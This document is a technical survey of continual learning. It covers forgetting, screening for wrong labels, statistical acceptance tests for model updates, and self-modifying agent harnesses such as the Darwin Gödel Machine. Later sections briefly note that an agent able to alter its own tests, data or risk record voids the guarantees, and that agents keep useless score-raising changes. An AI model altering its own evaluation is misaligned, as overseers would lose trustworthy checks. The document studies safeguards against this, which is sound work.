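Most existing language models have no memory layers, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after the models' early training. In its tests, sparse updates adapted quickly with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper also compares two ways of choosing which memory slots to update. The one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence retained more when the new data gave only a weak signal, but the balance between learning and retention varied by task.

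### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training signal can matter as much as the choice of weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training favours the successful ones. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward recorded only success or failure and did not penalise departures from the old model.

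Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs from each method. The models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task while their scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level. Supervised fine-tuning brought similar gains on the new task but substantial losses on the unrelated benchmarks. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a large loss.

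Their explanation is that a model can solve a new task in many ways, and reinforcement learning reaches one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a sum with "12" 40% of the time, with "twelve" 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training keeps only the correct answers, the proportions become 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.69 from the old model. If a supervised dataset always has "twelve", the model learns to always write that, and the divergence is 2.30. Both models now always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the old model.

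Shenfeld and colleagues measured this divergence on the new task's inputs. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods in an image network small enough to train fully many times, and 71% in the language models. Developers can therefore use it as a warning sign without the old data that Störk's exact identity requires. In the image network, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation, including 58% for one weighted by Fisher importance, much like EWC's penalty. This suggests that EWC often penalizes the wrong changes.

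Two further experiments support the explanation. The first compared four training methods on the chemistry task, which differed in whether the model wrote its own answers and whether training also pushed it away from wrong ones. Only whether the model wrote its own answers affected how much it forgot. The second experiment trained the image network on a supervised dataset whose labels were as close as possible to the old model's outputs while still being correct. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Good retention therefore comes from the choice of training answers, and a developer can get it without reinforcement learning.

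The theory behind this is narrower than the experiments. The proof assumes a success-or-failure reward and a simplified family of models. It also concerns the divergence of the new model from the old, whereas the divergence in the other direction predicted forgetting best. The two usually rise and fall together, and the one used in the proof explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the image network. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why a shift on the new task damages performance on old ones, and whether the relation holds in the largest models.

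Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses expert demonstrations instead. The same model acts as the teacher when it has a demonstration in its prompt and as the student when it doesn't. The student writes answers, and training moves it towards the teacher on those answers. Models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning and forgot substantially less. One model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at earlier ones.

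Distillation generally needs a teacher stronger than the student, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes. Here the teacher's only advantage is the demonstration, so the method depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. If the demonstration were wrong, the teacher would mislead the student.

### A factory that cannot keep all its data

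Bosch, the German engineering company, needs models that predict when its production machines will require maintenance. It keeps introducing new product configurations while still producing older ones, and the machines generate too much sensor data to store in full and retrain on repeatedly. Feuerriegel (2026) studied this problem in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, using Bosch data on 25 product configurations over five years.

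The study combined continual-learning methods with robust optimisation, which trains a model to hold up under unfavourable conditions. Continual learning predicted better than alternatives including ordinary fine-tuning, online learning and a separate model for each configuration, and it reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. This is stronger practical evidence than another image benchmark, because in a factory a missed fault and a needless repair have different costs, which accuracy alone doesn't reflect. The advantage over separate models also suggests that learning from one configuration can improve predictions for others.

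*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a method tried at Bosch that reconstructs approximate old training examples from a model's weights and mixes them into the new training data. This is possible because gradient descent tends to settle on weights that separate the classes by a wide margin, and such weights retain traces of the training examples. The method can be combined with others, and it brought large gains on public image data and on Bosch's own machine data.

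The model thus serves as its own replay buffer, which has two drawbacks. A company that deleted old data for legal reasons may still hold some of it in the model. And if the network memorised wrong labels, the reconstructed examples may contain them too.

### When protection keeps a mistake

The same problem affects every family of methods. Suppose one example in task A's training data is mislabelled, and it is the only one with a nonzero second feature. Its features are (0, 1), and its label is 3 but should be 0. The network fits it by setting the second weight to 3. Task B later supplies correctly labelled examples with the same features, and ordinary training on B moves the weight to 0.

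The update corrects the network's prediction on the mislabelled example, but a test on A's training data would count this as forgetting. The loss on that example rises from 0 to ½ × 3² = 4.5 when measured against the wrong label and falls from 4.5 to 0 when measured against the correct one. Some of the forgetting that a developer measures on training examples may therefore be the network unlearning noise it had memorised.

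Each method would hinder the repair differently. Replay trains the network on the label 3 again, and EWC penalizes changes to the second weight because it rates that weight as important. Distillation trains the new model to keep answering 3, while projection blocks any change to the weight. With a separate module, the wrong weight stays in A's frozen copy.

Störk proves that protection anchored on training examples preserves memorised noise as if it were knowledge. He therefore anchors it on held-out examples, which the network has never trained on. In the example above, a held-out input with the correct label 0 shows that lowering the weight helps task A. A rule that forbids only increases in the held-out loss would allow the correction, but a rule that forbids any change would still block it.

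Held-out examples work well against random labelling mistakes, which differ from one sample to the next and average out in a large enough set. They do not help if everyone who labelled the data followed the same wrong instruction, because the held-out set then contains the same mistake and protects it.

Wrong labels can also mislead a developer into adding protection against forgetting. When Cao and colleagues put wrong labels into the first of several tasks, networks forgot that task faster than they did after training on correct labels. A developer who saw only the rapid forgetting might strengthen the protection and so preserve the errors. Stronger retention similarly carried the colour bias further in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

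Staying close to the old model has the same drawback. On-policy training removes the faults that the reward penalises but tends to leave the others in place. If we replace "twelve" in the sum example with a correct answer that contains a needless joke about goblins, and the reward ignores the joke, the joke appears in 20% of correct answers both before and after training.

### Screening for wrong labels

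A developer can limit these mistakes by finding suspect examples before the network learns them or before they enter the buffer. The usual signal is the loss. Networks tend to learn common patterns early and memorise exceptions later, so early in training a mislabelled example usually has a higher loss than a sound one. The loss is 0.11 if the model gives the stated label a probability of 0.9, and 3.0 if the probability is 0.05. The program can keep the low-loss examples and set the others aside.

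When tasks arrive in sequence, it is difficult to choose when to use loss to identify wrong labels. At the start of a new task, every example has a high loss because the network has not learned the task. After long training, even the wrong labels have a low loss because the network has memorised them. Cao and colleagues describe one method, CNLL, that first warms up the model and then separates examples by their losses. Another, SPR (self-purified replay), first learns features from the images without using their labels, then uses those features to help keep wrong labels out of the buffer. Both methods require more computation for training, and they clean incoming data but do not repair faults that the network has already learned.

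Millunzi's doctoral thesis, *Learning under Noise and Compositionality*, uses forgetting to identify faulty examples in the replay buffer. Her method, Alternate Experience Replay, switches between periods with and without replay. When replay stops, the network forgets stored examples that conflict with what it has otherwise learned, so their losses rise fast, while losses on sound examples stay more stable. The method uses this difference to decide which examples to remove from the buffer, then restores the earlier weights so that the forgetting does no lasting harm.

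In experiments, the method raised the share of correct labels in the replay buffer without making its contents less varied. Later tests covered mistakes by human labellers and labels taken from the web, in text as well as images. The method remained useful when few or none of the labels were wrong, and it added negligible training time. It is therefore a reasonable default for a developer who uses replay and cannot check the labels.

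ErrorEraser, the method by Cao and colleagues, works just after the network has learned a task. It has two stages:

1. A second model learns how common each combination of internal features is in the training data. An example labelled "dog" that looks unlike the other dogs gets a low probability, which marks it as suspect.
2. The program picks a few of the most suspect examples and briefly retrains the network to assign them to an artificial extra class. This moves them away from the real classes, so the network stops using them to decide what a dog looks like.

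Cao and colleagues added ErrorEraser to three types of continual-learning method and report higher accuracy and less forgetting with each. It treats each task's errors while that task's data are still available, so it needs no data from earlier tasks and works with methods that have no buffer. But it can't easily correct errors from a task whose data are gone, so it is best to run it after every task rather than wait for a fault to appear.

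### Hard examples that look like errors

All of these filters flag examples that don't fit, which can include correct ones. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare dog breed can have a high loss, be forgotten quickly and have unusual features. Millunzi observes that the losses on hard examples can rise as fast as those on mislabelled ones.

Suppose a set of 1,000 examples contains 200 wrong labels and 80 examples that are correct but hard. A filter removes 180 of the wrong labels and 60 of the hard examples. The share of wrong labels among the remaining 760 falls from 20% to 2.6%, but three quarters of the hard examples are gone, and the network may now fail on the rare cases they represented. Average accuracy could still rise, so a developer has to test rare cases separately.

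Millunzi's sampling rule, Asymmetric Balanced Sampling, is meant to reduce this loss by keeping complex examples that appear sound. A person can also review the rejected examples, which here means checking 240 examples instead of all 1,000.

A filter can also make the opposite, equally serious mistake of accepting wrong labels. If most photographs of wolves are labelled "dog", they form a large, consistent group. Their losses fall early, their features look common within the class, and the filter may reject the few correct labels instead. Screening by fit works against scattered errors, but detecting consistent ones requires an independent source of truth, such as a sensor reading, an expert or a program's test results.

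### Matching the method to the conditions

If the developer still has all the old data and enough compute, retraining on the full mix of old and new data remains the safest choice. Otherwise, Störk suggests first measuring how much the tasks' features overlap and whether the tasks need the same answers where they do. Projection suits tasks with separate features, and shared weights suit tasks that agree. If the tasks conflict, some loss is unavoidable, and the choice of method only affects which tasks bear it.

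| Conditions | Suitable method | Check against old mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples are available | Replay, with more for the material that suffers most | Screen the buffer and review the rejected examples |
| No old data, but new inputs resemble old ones | Distillation from the old model | Test the old model on held-out examples first |
| No old data, and new inputs look different | Projection, or EWC if the weights' importance is already on record | Estimate what to protect from checked examples |
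| The system always knows the current task | Separate adapters | Test each adapter before freezing it |
| A language model has to learn many separate facts | Sparse memory | Verify the facts before training |
| A language model has a reliable reward for the new task | On-policy reinforcement learning | Look for habits that the reward ignores |
| A language model has good demonstrations but no reward | Self-distillation | Check the demonstrations |

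## Testing a candidate update before accepting it

None of these methods guarantees a sound update, so a developer can test each update before accepting it. Training produces a new version, called the candidate, while the current version, called the incumbent, stays in use. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it passes an acceptance test. The same procedure suits agent memory, where the candidate may be the current memory with one record added or rewritten.

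### The procedure

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, set out a procedure for robots that carries over to most other systems:

1. The developer fixes the terms in advance: which candidate and incumbent to compare, how much the candidate must gain on the new task, which old tasks to protect, how much it may lose on each, how many trials to run, and what risk of a wrong acceptance is tolerable.
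2. Both versions attempt the same fresh trials from the same starting conditions.
3. The developer calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the two versions on each task. The candidate replaces the incumbent if every interval lies on the acceptable side of its limit, and the developer rejects it if any interval lies entirely on the wrong side. Otherwise the developer defers the decision for lack of evidence and keeps the incumbent.

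Suppose the candidate has to gain at least 5 points on the new task and may lose at most 5 on an old one. The interval for the new task runs from +8 to +20, so the candidate meets the first requirement and the decision depends on the old task. The developer accepts the candidate if the interval for the old task runs from −3 to +2, and rejects it if the interval runs from −12 to −7. If it runs from −9 to +1, the developer defers, because the candidate could have lost more than 5 points or none. A second test of the same candidate needs new trials and counts as a new attempt.

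The developer should set the terms of the test before running it, so that a protected task can't be dropped after the candidate fails it. The trials have to be fresh because the developer usually picked the candidate for its good score on development examples, and part of that score was luck. Running the current version and the candidate on the same trials ensures that neither gets an easier set.

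Trials in a learned simulator can't replace real ones. In a separate experiment, Ma and Wu used a simplified model of a pushing task to search for a good action. After 256 queries, the chosen action's success rate was about 41 percentage points higher in the model than in the true environment. Drawing new simulated trials for every query did not help, because they all contained the same model error.

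The test detects losses only on the tasks it includes. Small allowed losses can also add up over many updates if the developer compares each candidate with the last accepted version rather than a fixed earlier one.

### When accepting updates helps on average

Every acceptance test sometimes lets a harmful update through and sometimes stops a useful one. Cheng and colleagues derive a break-even rule for this trade-off. Accepting updates improves the system on average only if

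p · α · G > (1 − p) · β · L

Here p is the probability that a proposed update is beneficial, G is the average gain from a beneficial update, and L is the average loss from the others. The test accepts a beneficial update with probability α and a harmful one with probability β.

In this invented example, a fifth of proposals are beneficial (p = 0.2), with an average gain of 2 points, and the rest cost 3 points on average:

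| Test | α | β | Gain per proposal | Loss per proposal | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.40 | −2.00 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | +0.12 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.03 |

If the moderate test accepted 10% of harmful updates instead of 5%, the gains from good updates would only offset the losses from harmful ones. The strict test accepts fewer than half as many harmful updates as the moderate test, but the system improves only about a quarter as fast.

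A developer can lower β by requiring a candidate to pass several tests, if the tests miss different harmful updates. Two tests that each accept 20% of harmful updates will both accept only 4% of them if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they accept the same ones.

Cheng and colleagues checked this overlap on 479 comparisons of proposed instructions for a code-repair agent. Using the public tests, whose examples the agent could see, led to wrong approvals in 209 of them. Using a score from private tests and checks of how a program's outputs relate to one another led to 12. Adding a required pass on the public tests to that score changed none of the decisions, partly because the faulty benchmark programs in these comparisons already passed their public examples before any repair.

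### Why the choice of statistics matters

An acceptance test needs enough trials to tell a harmless candidate from a harmful one, and the number depends heavily on how the developer calculates the confidence interval. Ma and Wu calculate this number for a protected skill that has not changed. The test makes three comparisons (one for the new task and two for old ones), allows a loss of 5 percentage points on each old task, and keeps the risk of ever accepting a bad update at or below 5%.

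Score each pair of trials +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they do equally well. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the average score that extends

√(2 ln(2m/α_t) / n)

in each direction, where n is the number of pairs, m is the number of comparisons, and α_t is the share of the 5% risk assigned to attempt t. (This α_t is separate from the α in the break-even rule.) On the first attempt, α_t is about 0.03, and the interval shrinks to 5 points only after 4,229 pairs. Three comparisons with two versions each then require 25,374 trials.

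The formula uses only the range of possible scores, from −1 to +1, and doesn't account for how much the scores vary. For a thousand trials, it gives the same width whether the two versions disagree on half of them or on none.

The paired binomial method counts the candidate's wins and losses separately and sets an upper bound on the true rate of each. If the candidate's true loss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 117 pairs would be 0.95¹¹⁷, or about 0.25%. This is just below the risk that the test assigns to each bound, so 117 pairs per comparison are enough, or 702 trials in all.

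A tighter margin widens the gap. If the allowed loss is 2.5 points, the requirement rises about fourfold with Hoeffding's inequality, to 16,913 pairs, and about twofold with the binomial method, to 237. But the binomial method loses much of its advantage when the versions often disagree. If the candidate wins 10% of pairs and loses another 10%, certifying that it loses no more than 5 points overall takes well over 1,000 pairs. Showing a gain on the new task can also take more than 117 pairs.

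More tasks and more attempts also increase the number of pairs needed, because the test must divide the same 5% risk among them. Ma and Wu give attempt t a share proportional to 1/t², so that the shares never add up to more than 5%. With ten comparisons on the eighth attempt, an unchanged skill needs 222 pairs per comparison with the binomial method and 8,519 with Hoeffding's inequality. The number per comparison grows slowly, but there are also more comparisons, so the totals rise to 4,440 and 170,380 trials.

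### What a careful test cost in simulation

Ma and Wu then ran these tests in a simple simulation of a robot that pushes objects. Each of ten tasks had an object that moved more or less easily, and the robot made a single push, aiming to move it a set distance. The robot started with two tasks and met the other eight one at a time. At each stage, the learner produced four candidates, and the acceptance test could use up to 2,000 trials, called episodes in the paper. An update kept to the terms if it gained at least 5 points on the new task and lost no more than 5 on any old one. The figures are percentages from 32 runs:

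| Rule | Updates adopted | Adopted updates that broke the terms | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | – | 100 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, no test | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 28.1 |
| Replay, no test | 100 | 5.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Hoeffding test | 0 | – | 100 | 31.4 |
| Paired binomial test | 37.1 | 0 | 60.4 | 59.6 |

A stage counts as a missed opportunity if at least one of the four candidates met the terms but the rule did not adopt one that did. If the rule adopted a candidate that met the terms, the stage does not count as missed, even if the other three also met them.

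The paired test never accepted an update wrongly, but it missed 60.4% of the available improvements, mostly because of the limited trial budget. After three adoptions, the test requires six comparisons, so 2,000 trials allow only 166 pairs per comparison. By the fourth attempt, even an unchanged skill needs 185 pairs. In effect, the rule could adopt at most three of the eight updates in each run, or 96 across 32 runs, and it adopted 95.

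Running more trials per stage removes most of the problem for the paired test. When Ma and Wu gave every test the same series of candidates, the paired test adopted 81 of 256 updates with 2,000 trials per stage and 229 with 20,000. The Hoeffding test adopted none with either number of trials. With 200 trials, neither test adopted any.

Plain replay did better than any test, but the simulation made replay unusually easy. The buffer could hold all 320 demonstrations, and their labels were correct apart from slight noise. The robot always knew which task it faced, and its controller had one adjustable number for each task plus one that all tasks shared, so it could learn a new task without disturbing the others. Replay never caused enough forgetting to violate the terms, so an acceptance test had no such harm to prevent. All 15 of replay's violations were updates that gained too little on the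 new task.

A learner that uses replay may still need testing, because a corrupted episode could enter the buffer, or the buffer could be too small, and without a test the learner would accept the faulty update. The simulation also doesn't show that the paired test would work well on a real robot, where changing one shared network may alter many old behaviours at once and produce frequent disagreements. Some check is necessary when the update method is poor, since the fine-tuned learner ended up performing worse than the robot that never learned anything new.

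### A skill that passed its test and still did harm

An acceptance test can give correct results for the tasks it covers and still approve a harmful update. This happened in Cheng and colleagues' study of a code-repair agent, where skills (short written instructions) from one family of tasks interfered with work on others. The nine families included problems about boundaries, ordering and missing values.

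The acceptance rule compared the agent's results on the same tasks using the current skill and using the proposed one. For each group of tasks, it estimated a lower limit on the average gain by repeatedly resampling the tasks and recalculating the average, a method called the bootstrap. The lower limit had to be above zero on the current family's private tests. On all other checks, including those for families the agent had already encountered, it could be no lower than −0.02, a loss of 2 percentage points. The rule also rejected any skill that led to an unsafe program.

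With only four tasks in a group, this standard is demanding, because a skill has to fix at least three of them to pass. If it fixes two and leaves the others unchanged, about 6% of the resamples contain neither of the fixed tasks, so the 95% lower limit is zero and the skill fails.

In each of eight runs, the rule accepted one skill, for problems about boundaries, and then rejected everything after it. The skill was sound, and one version told the agent to count values from the lower limit to the upper limit, including both ends. This instruction raised the score on boundary problems by 0.398, where 1 is a perfect score. But when the agent used it on every task, the score fell by 0.461 on problems about missing values and by 0.234 on rotation problems.

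| Use of the accepted skill | Average score over the run | Updates that lowered the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 0.775 | – |
| On every task | 0.713 | 6 of 8 |
| Only on its own family | 0.816 | 0 of 8 |

The rule accepted the skill in the first round, before the agent had met any other families, so there were no old tasks to check for losses. It then rejected later candidates, which left the harmful skill in place. A developer should therefore either test an update everywhere it will apply or limit its use to the tasks it passed.

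How strict the test should be also depends on how far an error can spread. In 27 more runs with the families in random order, Cheng and colleagues compared three rules with separate and shared memories. The agent scored 0.793 without any updates.

| Acceptance rule | Separate memory for each family | One shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0.848 | 0.785 |
| Looser rule, using average scores on public tests | 0.884 | 0.744 |
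| Accept every usable proposal | 0.871 | 0.696 |

Looser rules did better with separate memories and worse with a shared one. A harmful skill does less damage when it affects only one family, so by the break-even rule, missed improvements matter more. But the looser rules also accepted some harmful updates. With separate memories, the middle rule accepted 287 updates, 11 of which lowered the next score, while none of the 63 updates that the strict rule accepted did so.

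These results depend on the system knowing which family a task belongs to. When a trained classifier chose the memory, the average score under the strict rule fell from 0.848 to 0.810, and 8 of 46 accepted updates did harm. The benefit also depends on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, separate memories raised the score only from 0.909 without updates to 0.914, and the rule accepted just two updates across all 27 runs.

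### Formal limits on bad updates

Testing an update against a stated risk predates language-model agents. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed the idea for reinforcement learning in settings where a bad policy (the rule a system uses to choose its actions) could do harm. The user sets a minimum performance and a maximum risk of falling below it. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found".

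The algorithm evaluates the candidate using records from earlier policies to avoid trying out a bad policy on real users. If an old policy chose an advertisement with probability 0.2 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.4, the recorded result counts double. When a record contains several decisions, their weights multiply, so ten such doublings give the record a weight of 1,024. A few records can then dominate the estimate, which makes it hard to obtain a reliable lower limit on the candidate's performance.

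Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of the records to search for a candidate and the rest to test it once. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same records, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving each, the chance of wrongly approving at least one could reach 10%.

They also compared three ways to calculate the lower limit. The most cautious made no simplifying assumptions and needed 900 recorded attempts to improve safely on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. A better method of choosing the candidate reduced this to 400. The bootstrap could support an improvement after as few as 50 attempts, but its true error rate can exceed the stated limit for some kinds of data. In these experiments, the observed error rate stayed below 0.6%, compared with the allowed 5%.

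The algorithm can run repeatedly, with each accepted policy collecting data for the next search. The original paper mistakenly stated that the risk of accepting at least one bad policy, over any number of rounds, was at most twice the risk per round. Thomas (2017) corrected this in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. The limit after k rounds is k times the risk per round, so with a 5% risk per round it reaches 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, when it no longer guarantees anything. A developer who wants a limit for the whole sequence has to allow less risk on each test, as Ma and Wu do.

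### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some language-model agents propose changes to their own harness (the prompts, code and tools around a fixed model). The strictest rule for accepting such changes comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such a proof is usually impossible for a real agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with tests on programming tasks.

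The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent studied records of its own test runs, proposed a feature and added it to its own code. The modified agent first attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the most promising agents attempted a further 140. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

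The archive kept every agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Twice, a version in the line leading to the best agent scored below its parent, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line. A comparison system that always built on its latest version did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. Archiving and deployment therefore need different rules, because a poor version does little harm in an archive and may lead to a better one, but affects every task once it is in use.

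The scores that guide such a search are also noisy. An agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with the larger third test and a check on another benchmark, Polyglot. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system, *AIDE²*, that accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation.

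### When an agent keeps every higher score

Many self-modifying agents keep a change if it raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that such an agent runs a long series of experiments on the same examples without correcting for multiple comparisons. Suppose a useless change alters ten answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong. It has about a 38% chance of raising the score, so over a long run the agent will accept many useless changes.

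The proposed remedy is a test that gives each candidate a score, starting at 1. The score rises by 50% whenever only the candidate answers correctly, halves whenever only the incumbent does, and stays the same after a tie. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore stop testing and accept the candidate as soon as the score reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

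ZayxShawn tried this on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that revised their own instructions for school mathematics. In runs with one helpful change among many noisy proposals, 30% to 42% of the changes the simple rule accepted brought no improvement, while the betting test accepted only the helpful one. When no large improvement was available, the simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

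The betting test's drawback is that it rejects some small improvements. With these stakes, a candidate that wins 60% of the trials on which the versions differ will probably fail, because a loss sets it back more than a win advances it. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, and the proof doesn't cover reusing the test examples to guide later proposals. The evidence comes from one family of small models, with three to five runs per setting.

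### A limit for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the risk of wrongly accepting an update over the whole run, rather than in each test separately. If the limit is 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. A test uses up its share even if the update is rejected. The agent must not be able to change the test, its data or the record of how much risk has been used.

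The method was demonstrated on a network that classifies photographs. In each of two rounds, three versions were trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step), and the one that did best on development data was tested against the incumbent on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool of images. The first candidate was right where the incumbent was wrong on 3,941 draws and wrong where the incumbent was right on 954, so it replaced the incumbent. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development data, but it beat the incumbent on 401 fresh draws and lost on 405, so the incumbent stayed.

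Later improvements are harder to accept because the risk allowed for each test shrinks. In one calculation, a test with a 5% risk detected a gain of 0.10 about 29% of the time. By the tenth attempt, the test's share of the risk was 0.045%, and it detected the same gain less than 5% of the time.

Simulations gave mixed results on whether the run-wide limit is worthwhile. On a numerical problem, a quick screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while the run-wide limit allowed none in 2,000 runs. The limit raised the final score from 75.8% to 77.7% but required almost nine times as many trials. A plain 5% limit on each test did equally well with slightly fewer trials than the run-wide limit. In other simulations, the run-wide limit led to fewer wrong acceptances than the plain limit but a lower final score. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented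 were of changes with no effect, so preventing them did not raise the score, and the system also accepted fewer useful changes (5.03 per run against 5.36 in one setting). A run-wide limit is therefore most useful when a single wrong acceptance would do serious harm.

The usual proofs of these limits assume that the tasks and the evaluator do not depend on the learner, as Sengupta (2026) notes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, which builds on the same method. A self-modifying agent that generates its own data or tests violates this assumption. The limits may still hold for such an agent, but nobody has proved that they do. Sengupta left the test for harness changes out of the live software experiments because it took too long, so the gains of four and five tasks out of 52 in those experiments are not evidence that the test works.

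*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cautious rule can also stop an agent from improving once it is good. The paper's rule requires enough gain on the tasks the agent now fails and limits the average change, up or down, on the tasks it now solves. Suppose the agent fails 30% of tasks and the rule allows an average change of 2 points on the other 70%. In the worst case, all of that change is loss, which lowers the overall score by 1.4 points. A candidate that succeeds on a tenth of the failed tasks gains 3 points, so its overall score rises by at least 1.6 points, before allowing for measurement error.

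As the agent improves, it has fewer failures left to fix, so fixing them can offset less of the loss an update might cause. If measurement error adds up to 5 points, no further update can pass once the agent fails less than about 6.9% of its tasks, because even fixing every failure would not offset the error and the allowed change. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that measures each candidate's own losses instead of assuming the worst. This rule can accept improvements beyond that point, but as the gains shrink, confirming them can take more and more trials.

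## How a system can get worse although every update was approved

An acceptance test evaluates one update at a time, so a system can pass every test and still end up worse than it began. The small losses that each test allows can add up. Test data can lose their value as evidence when a developer uses them repeatedly. A fault can also get through any number of tests if none of them covers it.

### Small losses that add up

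Suppose a developer accepts any candidate that scores no more than 2 points below the current version. A system that starts at 90% can fall to 88% after one update and to 70% after ten. This can happen even if every comparison is correct, because each candidate is compared with the version it replaces rather than with the original.

Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug only has to be not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug far worse than the first.

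Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps updating. They scored a simulated program on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A candidate version was acceptable if it was better on at least one score and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

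They compared six approval policies. The two simplest were to keep the first version permanently and to approve every candidate. Two more tested each candidate at the 5% level, one against the latest approved version and the other against the first. The last two, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, required a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Both also limited the total risk of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time steps, and aACP-BABR let the manufacturer regain some of that risk allowance by proving an improvement.

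In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal was acceptable relative to the version before it, but two in a row lowered both scores by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. The table gives the final sensitivity in percent and the highest average number of bad approvals within a window. A bad approval is one that was unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version.

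| Policy | Slow decline: sensitivity | Slow decline: bad approvals | Rise and fall: sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 0 | 69.7 | 0 |
| Approve everything | – | – | 71.1 | 15.0 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5 | 1.18 | 80.1 | 0.02 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 0.06 | 74.9 | 6.30 |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8 | 0 | 79.9 | 0 |
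| aACP-BABR | 77.7 | 0 | 79.9 | 0 |

When each candidate was compared with the latest version, sensitivity fell by about 7 points during the slow decline, and specificity fell by about as much. Comparing candidates with the first version prevented most of that loss but failed in the other simulation, because once the program had improved by 10 points, a candidate could lose most of that gain and still beat the first version.

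The two strict policies did well in both cases, but they are slow to approve good updates. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the program on a growing set of data, so most updates were improvements. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a specificity of 95% to 96%. Average specificity over the whole run was 92.8% under the policy that approved everything, but 85.8% under the strict policies because patients waited longer for the better versions.

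The strict policies also failed when the patient population changed in a way that kept reversing which version was better. The final specificity was then 63.2% with aACP-BAC, compared with 77.2% for the unchanged first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such protections limit the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could fully review the system every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

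### Raising the reference version

In an extreme example from Ma and Wu, a robot's success rate on a task rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. If the developer uses the first version as a fixed reference and allows a loss of 0.05, the last version passes, although it has lost everything the robot had gained.

Their remedy is to keep a reference version for each protected task and replace it only when a test shows a gain on that task. The test used to accept a candidate already gives a confidence interval for the difference in performance between the candidate and each task's reference. If the whole interval is at or above zero, the accepted candidate becomes the new reference for that task; otherwise the old one stays.

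Suppose the confidence interval for the rise from 0.30 to 0.90 runs from +0.50 to +0.68. The version at 0.90 becomes the reference, so later candidates must reach at least 0.85, and the one at 0.26 fails. A candidate at 0.88 may pass, but it does not become the reference, so the next candidate must also reach 0.85. As long as the confidence intervals are right, accepted versions cannot fall more than one tolerance below the reference, however many updates follow.

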